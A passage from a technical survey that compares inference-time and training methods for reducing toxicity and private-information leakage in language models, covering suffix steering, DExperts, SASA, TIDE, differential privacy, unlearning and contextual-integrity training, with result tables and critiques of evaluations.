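Cai and colleagues intended this, since they define the goal as rejecting the request for a correct address, but they did not check whether the model remained useful. The question put to the model can identify replies that contain an email address, but it can hardly distinguish private addresses from public ones. A controller that blocks all addresses would also get a perfect score, but it would fail a user who asks for a company's published support address or wants an address copied from a letter into a form.

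The address also remains in the weights, so the model can still produce it if the controller is missing or an attacker removes it. Cai and colleagues measured which layers suffix steering changed most, and for privacy these were mainly the final ones. They suggest that the final layers control low-level features of the output, such as whether an email address appears.

The paper demonstrates suffix steering on in-context private information but does not test it. The model plays Merlin in the party game *The Resistance: Avalon*, where Merlin must hide his identity. Without control, the model introduced itself as Merlin. The suffix used for steering was a question about whether the reply had avoided the word "Merlin", and the steered reply did avoid it. A reply that gave the secret away through hints would also pass, because the question covers only the word. It is an open question whether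 suffix steering can keep Kate's health out of a meeting summary while leaving the budget in.

### Steering as a source of training data

On general helpfulness and harmlessness, suffix steering by itself achieved little. Cai and colleagues compared replies from the steered and the uncontrolled Llama-2-7b-chat, so 50% would mean no difference:

| Method | Harmless | Helpful | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
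| Suffix steering | 53.6% | 50.8% | 52.2% |
| DPO on pairs made with suffix steering | 56.8% | 60.4% | 58.6% |
| DPO on pairs made with prompts | 60.4% | 59.6% | 60.0% |

A tester needs about 2,000 comparisons to distinguish 52.2% from 50% with 95% confidence. One published example shows how modest the improvement can be. When a user asks how much water to put in a car's petrol tank, the uncontrolled model apologises for not knowing the car's specifications. The steered model first says that the amount depends on the engine and the climate, and only then warns that water can damage the engine.

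Training on the steered replies with DPO worked better than steering itself. DPO learns from the differences between many pairs of replies, so it may pick up a consistent tendency that is too weak to decide a single comparison. A developer who can train the model could therefore use suffix steering to generate preference pairs overnight, when 55 seconds per reply matters less, and deploy a trained model that runs at normal speed. However, pairs made with prompts did slightly better overall and don't require gradients, so the advantage of using suffix steering to generate them is unproven.

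### Combining several controls

Cai and colleagues also combined two prefix controllers in one model to make its replies both happier and calmer, and they used suffix steering to make replies both helpful and harmless. They report no results for combining toxicity and privacy controls, the case that matters here, so their claim that controllers are composable remains untested for that pair.

The gradient analysis shows why the wording of a combined requirement matters. The test prompt described someone leaving a stable job to start a business, and the aim was to make the model's response less fearful and less excited. With two separate questions, the combined gradient was a linear combination of the two individual gradients, as calculus predicts for a weighted sum of scores. A single question about both emotions moved the internal states in a different direction. A developer who asks "Was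 the response toxic or did it reveal private information?" may therefore get a different result from one who asks two questions and adds the gradients.

An average over more requirements can also hide a serious failure. *Chain of Risk* (2026), which steers reasoning models on several safety principles at once, scores 20 principles from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) and reports both the mean and the maximum. If 19 principles score 1 and one scores 5, the mean is only 1.2. The paper also scores a model's reasoning separately from its final answer, since harmful content may appear in just one of them. A suffix about only "the last response" could miss toxic or private text in reasoning that the user can also read.

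### Can the model judge itself?

Suffix steering uses the model's verdict on its draft without checking it. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that models show biases when they evaluate text, including sycophancy and sensitivity to the order of options, but argue that these generally do not affect their method. This is convincing for order, because the model rates one reply at a time instead of choosing between two, but less convincing for other errors. A model that doesn't recognise an insult in dialect will give the draft a good score, so the search will never start.

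For toxicity, the Perspective scores provide an independent check. They fell along with the model's own estimate, so the two agree at least in part. A developer with a different requirement needs a similar check. Before using a suffix, they can ask the model the question about a few hundred human-labelled replies and count how often it answers correctly.

If the model judges badly, training may help. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) describes how to teach a model to check its own replies. The model answers safety-related prompts several times. A stronger "expert" model then checks each answer against written safety rules and produces an explanation and a verdict, which serve as training examples. The method uses the model's own answers because those are the ones it will later have to judge. This training changes the weights and requires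 an outside judge, both of which suffix steering otherwise avoids.

An outside judge can also miss some toxic replies. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* also uses gradients at inference time, but evaluates safety with Llama Guard 3, whose 14 categories include hate and privacy but not ordinary rudeness. A rude reply could therefore be toxic by Perspective's definition and still pass Llama Guard 3.

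*Self-Guard* (2026) uses the model's existing knowledge of safety without prompting it to judge its output. It runs a set of harmful prompts with and without a safety instruction and averages the shift in the model's hidden states. During generation, it keeps the instruction in place and adds a multiple of this average shift to strengthen the instruction's effect. This requires no drafts, gradients or step-size search, but unlike suffix steering, it adds the same vector whatever the model is about to write.

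## Comparing the methods on toxicity

On GPT-2, training with a toxicity classifier as the reward reduced toxicity more than the decoding methods of the time did, with a similar or smaller loss of fluency. The evidence for newer models is weaker, because researchers who develop inference-time methods seldom train a model for comparison. Test conditions also differ between papers, so each table below shows results from only one paper.

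### Steering GPT-2 with two other models

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*, steered GPT-2 large with two further language models. They fine-tuned an "expert" on about 1.4 million harmless online comments and an "anti-expert" on about 160,000 toxic ones. Before each token, all three models compute their probabilities, and the program combines them:

π(z) ∝ p(z) × (p₊(z) / p₋(z))^α

Here p(z) is the base model's probability for token z, p₊(z) is the expert's and p₋(z) is the anti-expert's. The number α sets the strength and was 2 in the main tests. Suppose the base model gives "idiots" a probability of 0.6 and "often" 0.4. The expert gives them 0.3 and 0.7, and the anti-expert gives them 0.6 and 0.4. With α = 2, the weights are 0.6 × 0.5² = 0.15 and 0.4 × 1.75² = 1.23. Dividing each by their sum lowers the probability of "idiots" to 0.11.

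This is the exponential rule of controlled decoding with log(p₊/p₋) in place of the value V. Unlike V, the ratio indicates only whether the next token is more typical of harmless or toxic comments.

The anti-expert accounts for most of the reduction in toxicity. On 10,000 non-toxic prompts with 25 continuations each, GPT-2 large had a toxicity probability of 52.0%. The expert alone was hardly better, at 46.4%. The base model had a toxicity probability of 19.1% with only the anti-expert and 12.8% with both.

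The two extra models can be small and quick to train. Experts based on the smallest GPT-2 reduced toxicity probability to 11.8%, though with higher perplexity. Training on about 650 comments, which took three minutes on one graphics card, was enough to match GeDi, the best earlier method. Liu and colleagues also steered GPT-3 Ada through OpenAI's API, which returned only the 100 most probable tokens, and reduced its toxicity probability from 51.5% to 11.1%.

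Human annotators labelled the comments, although Hartmann and colleagues describe the labels as Perspective scores. DExperts was therefore not trained directly on scores from the classifier used to evaluate it.

### Training and decoding on GPT-2

Lu and colleagues compared PPO and Quark with these decoding methods on the same 10,000 prompts:

| Method | What it changes | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Rise in perplexity | Distinct word pairs |
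|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | – | 0.527 | 52.0% | – | 0.85 |
| PPLM | Internal states | 0.520 | 51.8% | 28% | 0.86 |
| DAPT (more pre-training on non-toxic text) | Weights | 0.428 | 36.0% | 23% | 0.84 |
| GeDi | Token probabilities | 0.363 | 21.7% | 136% | 0.84 |
| DExperts | Token probabilities | 0.314 | 12.8% | 27% | 0.84 |
| PPO | Weights | 0.218 | 4.4% | 26% | 0.80 |
| Quark | Weights | 0.196 | 3.5% | 10% | 0.80 |

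This section compares rises in perplexity over plain GPT-2 because the published values are not directly comparable. Lu and colleagues list a perplexity of 32.4 for DExperts and 14.3 for PPO, which makes PPO's text look far more fluent. But they copied the DExperts figure from Liu and colleagues, who measured 25.5 for plain GPT-2, whereas Lu and colleagues measured 11.3. Each method raised perplexity by about a quarter over its own baseline, though comparing these rises assumes that the two measurements differ by a constant factor. PPO and Quark also made the text slightly less varied than DExperts did.

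The methods again differ less in the human ratings than in the scores from Perspective, which also supplied the reward for PPO and Quark. Raters judged Quark's text less toxic than DExperts' in 14% of comparisons and more toxic in 10%. They judged Quark's text less toxic than DAPT's in 12% and more toxic in 12%, although DAPT's toxicity probability was ten times as high.

However, the human ratings don't show that the classifier is wrong. If all prompts were equally risky, about 1.8% of DAPT's continuations and 0.1% of Quark's would be toxic, so raters who compare single continuations would rarely see a toxic one. To detect a difference, a human comparison needs many more texts, or prompts that provoke toxicity more often.

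The training methods also did better on the creative-writing prompts, where toxicity probability was 4.8% for PPO and 1.8% for Quark, compared with 15.6% for DExperts. GeDi's was 5.0%, close to PPO's, but its perplexity was more than twice that of DExperts.

A later table appears to reverse this result, but it can't show whether decoding had overtaken training, because its scores may come from different versions of Perspective. *Large Language Models Can Become Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (Ko, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists a toxicity probability of 2.1% for DExperts, lower than PPO's 4.4% and Quark's 3.5%. The PPO and Quark figures are unchanged from 2022, but the DExperts figure has dropped from 12.8%, and the figure for plain GPT-2 has dropped from 52.0% to 19.1%. The most likely reason is a newer version of Perspective, and Ko and colleagues warn that the versions may differ.

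*TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) adds DPO to the trained baselines PPO, Quark and DAPT, and compares all four with a decoding method called TRACE. TRACE first fits a hidden Markov model, a much simpler kind of sequence model, to text from the base model. It then estimates how likely each next token is to lead to toxic text by averaging over all possible continuations in the simpler model, which is impossible in practice for a large language model. The hidden Markov model needs no retraining for a new requirement, but the estimates are only as good as its imitation of the base model. The researchers built hidden Markov models for GPT-2 large and Gemma-2B.

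### Steering by distance from toxic text

Ko and colleagues' own method, SASA, needs no second language model. They ran about 2 million human-labelled comments through the base model and recorded its internal state at the last token of each. They then calculated a flat boundary between the toxic and non-toxic comments, using each group's average state and the spread common to both groups.

During generation, SASA tries each likely next token and measures how far the resulting state lies from the boundary, with negative distances on the toxic side. It converts these distances into numbers that add up to 1, multiplies them by a strength setting and adds the results to the tokens' log-probabilities. In one example, this reduced the probability of continuing "I wish you" with "die" from 0.03 to 0.003. SASA scores the text only up to the candidate token, so it may miss a harmless word that usually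 leads to an insult.

The main comparison was with RAD (reward-augmented decoding), which takes its scores from a separately trained reward model. Ko and colleagues tested both on Llama-2-7B without any alignment training. The "challenging" prompts are a subset of RealToxicityPrompts that reliably provoked toxic text from several models:

| Method and strength | Maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Perplexity | Maximum toxicity, challenging prompts | Toxicity probability, challenging prompts | Perplexity |
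|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.323 | 5.1 | 0.870 | 97.4% | 5.3 |
| RAD, 100 | 0.217 | 5.7 | 0.684 | 76.5% | 5.9 |
| RAD, 500 | 0.143 | 6.4 | 0.481 | 49.9% | 7.3 |
| SASA, 100 | 0.146 | 7.3 | 0.528 | 56.9% | 7.0 |
| SASA, 500 | 0.101 | 7.6 | 0.426 | 44.7% | 7.2 |

SASA reached the lowest toxicity, but it was not always the better choice. On non-toxic prompts, RAD at full strength matched the toxicity of SASA at strength 100 and had lower perplexity. On challenging prompts at full strength, SASA was less toxic and slightly more fluent than RAD.

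Neither method was reliable on challenging prompts. Even with the strongest setting, 45% of these prompts produced at least one toxic continuation out of 25. Banning 403 offensive words further reduced SASA's expected maximum toxicity from 0.426 to 0.178, but raised perplexity from 7.2 to 19.7.

SASA worked better on a model that had already learned from human preferences. On the challenging prompts, it lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 0.727 to 0.234 and its toxicity probability from 89.2% to 17.1%. Ko and colleagues suggest that alignment training makes toxicity easier to recognise in a model's internal states. This is plausible, but the two Llama models also differ in generation and pre-training data. A cleaner test would compare the pretrained and aligned versions of the same model.

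Like the tests of suffix steering, this stress test shows that alignment training left a large amount of toxicity for inference-time control to remove. As with other stress tests, the 89.2% figure can't be used to predict results in ordinary conversations.

### Changing the prompt's embeddings

An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token when it enters the model. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, lower toxicity by changing the embeddings of the prompt. Their method, TIDE, works as follows:

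1. The model continues the prompt, and a toxicity classifier scores the continuation.
2. The program makes 8 or 16 copies of the embeddings with small random changes, and the model writes a continuation from each.
3. The program estimates which direction raises toxicity and moves the embeddings the opposite way.
4. It repeats these steps until the score falls below 0.5, or for at most ten rounds.

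If X stands for the embeddings and Φ(X) for the toxicity of the continuation, the estimate in step 3 is

g = (1/N) × Σ [(Φ(X + μUᵢ) − Φ(X)) / μ] × Uᵢ

where U₁ to U_N are the random changes and μ is their size. A change that made the text more toxic counts in favour of its direction, and one that made it less toxic counts against. The method therefore needs no gradients from either the model or the classifier. The changes are so small that the embeddings still correspond to the original words.

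Saglam and Kalogerias ran the competing methods again and scored all the output afresh, which avoids the problem of old Perspective scores. The results for GPT-2 large on the challenging prompts show how much temperature matters:

| Method | Maximum toxicity, temperature 0.1 | Perplexity | Maximum toxicity, temperature 1.0 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.591 | 4.1 | 0.912 | 7.7 |
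| DExperts | 0.527 | 4.2 | – | – |
| GeDi | 0.297 | 7.5 | – | – |
| DeStein (steers internal states) | 0.116 | 8.7 | – | – |
| RAD, strength 100 | 0.134 | 7.2 | 0.366 | 12.2 |
| SASA, strength 100 | 0.579 | 4.2 | 0.448 | 13.6 |
| TIDE | 0.156 | 5.5 | 0.324 | 14.0 |

Within each column, SASA halved toxicity at temperature 1.0 and had almost no effect at 0.1. The toxicity figures cannot be compared across the two temperatures, because the researchers drew 25 continuations per prompt at 1.0 and 3 at 0.1.

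Low temperature exaggerates the base model's preferences. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at temperature 1 have probabilities of 0.983 and 0.017 at temperature 0.1. A correction that multiplies the second token's odds by ten would then raise its probability to only 15%, compared with 87% at temperature 1. RAD still worked at temperature 0.1, possibly because its reward model scores each token separately, while SASA's scores have to add up to 1 and so differ less. Developers should test any decoding method at the temperature the finished service will use.

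TIDE's results look best on toxicity probability, which fell from 63.9% to 0.3% at the low temperature. But TIDE keeps searching until a continuation's Perspective score is below 0.5, and the evaluation then counts Perspective scores above 0.5. Saglam and Kalogerias therefore rescored the low-temperature continuations with Detoxify. TIDE and the RAD setting closest to it in perplexity scored almost the same on GPT-2 large (0.114 for TIDE and 0.121 for RAD) and Llama-3.1-8B (0.123 and 0.127), but TIDE scored clearly lower on Qwen3-4B (0.091 and 0.237).

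Like suffix steering, TIDE was not compared with best-of-K. On Llama-3.1-8B, TIDE took an average of 3.15 rounds with 17 continuations in each, or about 54 per prompt. Best-of-54 with the same classifier might do as well without access to the embeddings. All four models were pretrained without safety training, and the study included no version trained to be less toxic, so it doesn't show how TIDE compares with RLHF or whether TIDE would improve an aligned model.

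### Steering only some of the tokens

Steering usually changes a model's internal states at every token. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is necessary. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They combined the ten features most specific to toxic prompts into one vector and used it to push the model's states away from toxicity. At each token, they chose at random whether to apply the push.

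On Llama-3.1-8B, steering half of the tokens achieved more than 95% of the toxicity reduction from steering all of them. On Gemma-2 2B, perplexity and repetition rose with the share of steered tokens, so steering fewer tokens preserved more fluency. Eshraghi and colleagues tuned the steering strength for full steering and kept it fixed, so it remains unclear whether weaker steering at every token would work equally well.

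Random selection is a useful baseline for methods that choose where to intervene. Value-filtered decoding, for instance, trains a scorer to find the tokens that need changing. If the scorer did no better than random selection at the same rate of intervention, it would not be worth the extra computation.

A small change in wording may be enough to lower the toxicity score sharply. In one published example, the uncontrolled model continued a chat log with a complaint about being depressed that contained a swear word, and a RoBERTa classifier gave it a toxicity of 0.17. The steered model instead wrote that the speaker was "so tired of this", and the score fell below 0.0001. The original complaint was hardly hostile, and steering mainly removed the swear word.

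Steering half the tokens or fewer also reduced toxicity more than a long safety instruction did. Both models appear to be the pretrained versions, which often ignore instructions, so the instruction was a weak baseline. The study did not compare steering with a training-based method, and it relied on one toxicity classifier.

### Different standards for different users

The comparisons so far apply a single standard of toxicity, although people disagree about what is offensive. *Beyond a Global Norm* (Diaconescu, Slănină et al., 2026) compares seven inference-time methods that adapt replies to an individual user. The base model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been trained on human preferences.

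The researchers used PRISM, a dataset in which identifiable participants rate replies from language models. They measured how far each new reply was from the reply that the user had liked best, by averaging the absolute differences between their Perspective scores in six categories, such as insults and threats. The table gives the average reduction in this error over three runs of 200 prompts, with the standard deviation:

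| Method | How it works | Reduction in error | Adapts to the individual user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| URIAL | Adds a safety instruction and examples to the prompt | 47.4% ± 7.0 | Little |
| PCAA | Adds a partly user-specific vector to the internal states | 34.6% ± 0.9 | Yes |
| CGD | Penalises next tokens that Detoxify scores as toxic | 33.6% ± 8.5 | Yes |
| CRR-L₁ | Picks the reply closest to the user's profile | 31.2% ± 3.9 | Yes |
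| EADS | Uses the DExperts formula, with prompts in place of fine-tuned experts | 28.9% ± 5.2 | Little |
| CRR-M | Same as CRR-L₁, with a different measure of distance | 28.5% ± 3.9 | Yes |
| PBPO | Rewrites the user's prompt | 28.4% ± 8.6 | Little |

Apart from URIAL's lead, most of the differences are too small to rank the methods. The last column gives the results of a separate test of whether toxicity fell most in the categories each user was most sensitive to. URIAL, EADS and PBPO did little better than chance on this test. They apparently moved closer to users' preferences by making replies milder for everyone.

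URIAL reduced error by a large amount, but it had the lowest accuracy on MMLU. EADS kept the most knowledge and had the lowest perplexity, but its reduction in error was among the smallest. Rewriting the prompt can change the question. When a user wrote about men being "falsely accused of sexual harassment", PBPO changed this to "unjust accusations" of "sexual misconduct", and the error rose by 67%, whereas it fell by 65% with URIAL, which left the wording alone.

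The user profiles reflect more than each user's preferences. A profile is an average of the Perspective scores of the replies that a user rated, with more weight on replies the user disliked. Suppose two users each rate two replies, and each user gives both replies the same rating. The first user's pair has insult scores of 0.6 and 0, and the second user's pair has scores of 0.1 and 0. Neither user has shown any preference about insults, but the first gets a sensitivity of 0.3 and the second 0.05. Diaconescu and colleagues acknowledge that a profile may reflect which replies a user happened to see, or the classifier's biases, as much as real sensitivity.

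The benefits also varied between groups. URIAL worked well for white and mixed-race users, and the classifier-guided method, CGD, for Asian and Hispanic users. PBPO's replies were further from mixed-race users' preferences than the uncontrolled model's were. Some groups were small, so the exact order may not be reliable. A developer who wants to personalise toxicity limits should ask users directly what they find acceptable, then check the results for each group separately.

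## What training does to leakage of private information

A model that does not disclose a phone number when asked may still have the number in its weights. Training can reduce leakage through suppression, which makes disclosure less likely, or through removal, which keeps the data out of the weights or erases it from them. RLHF works by suppression, and later training can weaken its effect even if the new training data contains no private information.

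### Suppression and removal

Rewarding a model for withholding addresses can make disclosure rare. But the RLHF objective contains no term for what the weights store, so a model can earn the full reward by learning to refuse, without forgetting the addresses. Refusing is probably easier to learn than forgetting, because the same refusal works for every address, while each address would have to be erased separately. Lee and colleagues found that DPO similarly left a model's toxic features in place and bypassed them. Training on general preference data may not even suppress disclosure, since Li and colleagues measured 12% more leakage of in-context information after RLHF.

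Suppression may be enough if users can only exchange text with a model that never changes. It is less reliable if the developer publishes the weights or if anyone trains the model further.

### Leakage after training on unrelated facts

In an August 2026 preprint, Zhang and Mireshghallah tested whether further training makes memorised addresses easier to obtain. They used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer against a known correct one. Unlike RLHF, RLVR needs no human preferences or reward model.

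The training data consisted of 1,052 short factual questions about obscure subjects, with answers from Wikipedia. It contained no email addresses. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. An answer scored 1 if it contained the correct text, 0.1 if it did not and 0 if it was empty. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) then made the answers that scored above the average for their question more probable.

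Before and after this training, the researchers asked for the addresses of 200 people in the Enron corpus. They also asked each model to list any Enron addresses it knew:

| Model | Recall of the 200 addresses | Genuine addresses listed | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.005 → 0.050 | 0 → 16 | 86.3% → 81.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.050 → 0.135 | 5 → 65 | 12.9% → 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.155 → 0.370 | 50 → 83 | 8.8% → 8.8% |

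The number of addresses recovered from DeepSeek-V3.1 rose from 31 to 74. Its recall of invented decoy addresses stayed at zero and the precision of its lists stayed at 82%, so the model was recalling more real addresses, not just guessing more freely.

Changes in refusal rates explain little of the increase. The share of requests Qwen3.5-397B answered rose from 87% to 93%, but its recall almost tripled, and DeepSeek's refusal rate did not change. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the 60 MMLU questions stayed between 78% and 89% during training. A developer who checked only refusals and general knowledge would have missed the leak.

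The result does not transfer directly to RLHF. Zhang and Mireshghallah trained only without a KL penalty. The one training question they print is about a named person's birthday. The birthday is public, but recalling a detail about an obscure name is similar to recalling an email address, so training on arithmetic might have had a smaller effect.

The table also shows each model's best checkpoint, which overstates the typical increase, but this can hardly explain a rise from 31 addresses to 74. All the evidence comes from one corpus and one kind of personal data, and the three models differ in family as well as size.

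### What each stage of RLHF memorises

RLHF can also add private information to a model, because each of its three stages uses data. Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) compared the stages in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* by using the same synthetic data in different stages. They worked mainly with Gemini Nano-1, a 1.8-billion-parameter Google model, and 6,554 Python programs written by a larger model. They inserted invented file paths that resembled personal data, such as a folder named after a person, into about 1,500 of the programs.

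A code example counted as memorised if the model reproduced the missing part with at most 10% of it changed and a control model that had never seen the data did not. The researchers also tested IPO, the variant of DPO:

| Where the data entered | Code examples memorised | Personal-looking paths reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 17.6% | 50% |
| Reward model | 0.9% | 0% |
| Prompts for reinforcement learning | Under 0.5% | – |
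| IPO, Gemma 2B | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| IPO, Gemma 7B | 19.5% | 0.6% |

The reward model gives the language model only one score per reply, which carries very little of the original text. Reinforcement learning uses the prompts but discards the answers that came with them. IPO trains the language model directly on the preferred and rejected texts, so the model can learn to copy them. DPO also trains on these texts and may carry a similar risk, though Pappu and colleagues did not test it.

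The comparison with IPO is inexact because the researchers tested IPO on Gemma models instead of Gemini Nano-1. The difference is also large only for the code examples. For the file paths, 0.6% is close to the reward model's 0% and far below the 50% for fine-tuning.

Models often still reproduced fine-tuning data after reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model reproduced the personal-looking paths in 54.8% of completions. After reinforcement learning, the rate was unchanged with a strong KL penalty (0.5), but fell to 46.8% with a weaker one (0.1) and 12.6% with a very weak one (0.005). Of the 319 code examples memorised in fine-tuning, between 43% and 47% remained memorised. According to the paper's abstract, most memorised examples remain so after reinforcement learning, which is true of the paths under the two stronger penalties but not of the code.

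A KL penalty can help or harm privacy. It keeps the model close to its starting point, which preserves memorised data. In Zhang and Mireshghallah's experiment, staying close to the starting point might have limited the rise in leakage. A very weak penalty can also make a model's output useless. In one of Pappu and colleagues' runs, the model ended up answering every prompt with a single "#", the sign that starts a comment in Python.

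The fine-tuning set is the most important place for a developer to look for personal data. Preference data is safer when used to train a separate reward model than when used in IPO, but the reward model may still retain the data, so the developer should test it too before publishing it.

### Cleaning the data before training

Deleting personal data before training protects only against memorisation. Removing duplicates also makes a model less likely to memorise details that a filter misses.

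*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google filters certain personal information out of the training data for its Gemma 2 models. For the next generation, auditors compared the models' output with their training text and observed no personal information in the output they classified as memorised (*Gemma 3 Technical Report*, 2025). They had no unfiltered copy of the model for comparison, so the audit cannot show how much filtering contributed to this result. The audit also measured how often the models correctly continued a training text, not whether they would reveal a named person's address when asked.

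Filters remove only what they recognise, and even a perfect filter would leave the cues that Luo and colleagues describe.

### Limiting memorisation during fine-tuning

Some organisations need to train a model on sensitive records, for example to teach it how symptoms relate to diagnoses. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied when such training leads to memorisation, using student essays, synthetic job applications and clinical cases.

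Memorisation kept rising after the loss on held-out text reached its minimum, and stopped rising only after about ten times as many passes over the data. Smaller datasets and higher learning rates also increased it. Stopping training when held-out loss was lowest avoided much of the memorisation but protected rare details least. In one test, 20 of 2,000 training examples had a random four-digit number as the answer. The model memorised these numbers almost perfectly while the overall loss looked normal, because the other 1,980 examples determined when training stopped.

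The researchers propose a penalty that targets what a model has learned from individual records:

1. The developer divides the records at random into two halves.
2. A reference model trains on one half, and the developer then freezes it.
3. The final model trains on the other half, with a penalty on every token to which it gives a higher probability than the reference model does.

With p(z) for the final model's probability of token z, the usual version of the penalty is

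w × max(0, log p(z) − log p_ref(z))

If the final model gives the next digit of a patient's number a probability of 0.8 and the reference model gives it 0.1, the logarithms differ by 2.1 and the penalty applies. Both models might give a standard medical phrase a probability of 0.8, in which case the penalty would be zero. When w = 1, the penalty cancels the ordinary training signal for the digit, and a larger w pushes the digit's probability back down. This method does not require anyone to mark which parts of the text are private.

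In the test with 20 numbers, the penalty reduced memorisation to near the level of an untrained model, while the loss on held-out text rose by only a few thousandths. Ordinary measures against overfitting, such as dropout and weight decay, reduced memorisation much less. However, the penalty offers no formal guarantee, the final model is trained on only half the records, and the researchers did not test the defence against an attacker who adapts to it.

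### Differential privacy

Differential privacy does give a formal guarantee about memorised information. A training procedure satisfies it if, for any two datasets that differ in one record and any set S of possible trained models,

Pr(model in S, with the record) ≤ e^ε × Pr(model in S, without the record) + δ

The same must hold when the two datasets are swapped. A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a very small allowance for cases where the limit fails.

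Let S contain every model that gives Kate's phone number when a user asks for it. Suppose training without her record would produce such a model once in a million runs, by chance. If ε = 2 and we ignore δ, including her record can raise this probability to at most 7.4 in a million, because e² is about 7.4. For ε = 8, the limit is about 0.3%. For ε = 16, the formula gives a number above 1, so it guarantees nothing about Kate's number, although the real risk may be much lower.

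The usual training method is DP-SGD. At each step, the program calculates a separate gradient for every example and shrinks any that exceed a fixed size, so that no example can have a large effect. It then adds random noise to the total before updating the weights. Large batches help because the useful signal grows with the number of examples while the noise does not.

Sinha and colleagues used DP-SGD to train VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters, from scratch with ε ≤ 2. They prompted the model with 50 tokens from each of about 1 million samples of its training text and compared its output with the next 50 tokens. They detected no memorisation, whereas every Gemma model trained without differential privacy showed some.

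The guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, not one person. Repeated sequences count separately, and the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times. For seven sequences, the general rule for groups of records multiplies ε by seven, to 14, and e¹⁴ is about 1.2 million. Someone whose phone number appears on many web pages therefore has a much weaker guarantee than ε ≤ 2.

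When differential privacy is used only during fine-tuning, it protects only the fine-tuning records. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that such fine-tuning left knowledge from earlier training largely intact. Addresses that the model had already memorised would presumably survive too. Differential privacy can also be applied to other calculations on private data, such as computing a steering vector, but it then protects only the data used in that calculation.

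The main drawback is that the model knows less. VaultGemma answered 11% of the questions in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, compared with 40% for Gemma 3 1B. Ramesh and colleagues also had both models write encyclopedia articles on scientific topics and checked each claim against Wikipedia. On average, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. GPT-2 XL reached 39.1%, although the Wikipedia articles did not exist when OpenAI trained it.

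The researchers then trained GPT-2 on invented facts that occurred at different frequencies. Without differential privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes over the data. With ε = 30, it learned a fact only if the fact appeared 60 times per pass, and with ε of 13 or less, it learned none of the facts even at that frequency. The noise that prevents a model from memorising a phone number can thus also prevent it from learning a rare but useful fact, and the model often writes something false instead.

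### Unlearning

Unlearning methods are meant to remove the influence of particular data from a model after training. Ideally, the model then behaves as if it had never been trained on that data, without the expense of retraining. One reason for developing these methods is the European Union's data protection law, which gives people a right to have their data erased.

Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested five unlearning methods that fine-tune the weights. They invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, a blood type, a postcode and a social insurance number, and trained a model to memorise these details. They then applied each method to some of the data and audited the result with full access to the model.

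One method increases the model's loss on the data to be forgotten and uses a KL penalty to preserve its behaviour on other text. After this training, the model usually answered direct questions about postcodes with nonsense. Auditors still recovered up to 97% of the supposedly forgotten postcodes from its next-token scores, a leak that testing only its ordinary replies would have missed.

In earlier research, compressing a model by storing its weights less precisely brought back forgotten facts. Hu and colleagues found that it restored little of the private information in their tests, so failure to recover information this way is not evidence that it was erased.

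Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) also report in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* that a simple linear classifier can still extract information about the forgotten data from a model's internal states. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that fine-tuning on harmless data tended to restore the forgotten content, even though the data did not include it. These findings and the Enron results suggest that developers should repeat leakage tests after every later round of training.

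These methods aim to protect memorised information, and they may still reduce how much of it ordinary users see. But for a request to erase data, the available evidence supports calling them suppression unless an audit with access to the weights finds otherwise. Some products described as unlearning change only the prompt or the choice of tokens, which Hu and colleagues point out leaves the original information in the weights by design.

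### Training a model to judge disclosures

The methods for removing data don't help when a model needs the private information for its task. An assistant that books a medical appointment has to give the clinic the patient's name but may not need to pass on full insurance details. Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to distinguish which information in their context to share and which to withhold.

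They used GPT-4 to generate about 700 scenarios, each with a task, some details that the task required and some that the model should withhold. The model first reasoned about each detail and then wrote its reply. A program searched the reply for keywords and calculated the reward for GRPO:

reward = share of required details included − share of restricted details included

A reply in the wrong format received −1. In the meeting example, a summary that mentions the remaining funds but not Kate's health would earn 1. A summary that mentions both or neither would earn 0, so the model can't earn a reward by leaving out both.

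On 73 held-out scenarios, the share of replies from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that included every required detail and no restricted one rose from 29.7% to 48.4%. The researchers then used PrivacyLens, a separate benchmark with human annotations that tests what assistants disclose when they carry out tasks:

| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Replies that leaked | Helpfulness (0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.3% | 1.99 |
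| With an instruction to reason about disclosure | 44.8% | 2.13 |
| After reinforcement learning | 33.7% | 2.08 |

The improvement carried over to longer and more natural situations without making the model less helpful, but a third of the replies still leaked private information. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's overall leakage barely changed, from 18.2% before training to 18.5% after, but leakage among its helpful replies fell from 38.9% to 29.4%. The overall rate before training was low partly because the model often failed to help at all.

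Because the reward depends on keywords, it does not penalise a reply that reveals Kate's condition through hints.

Reinforcement learning may not be the best way to teach a model to limit disclosure while preserving useful information. *It Takes Two* (2026) describes a method that uses feedback to derive a separate target for each goal, then trains the model towards replies that both targets favour. The paper reports better results than GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, without expensive outside supervision.

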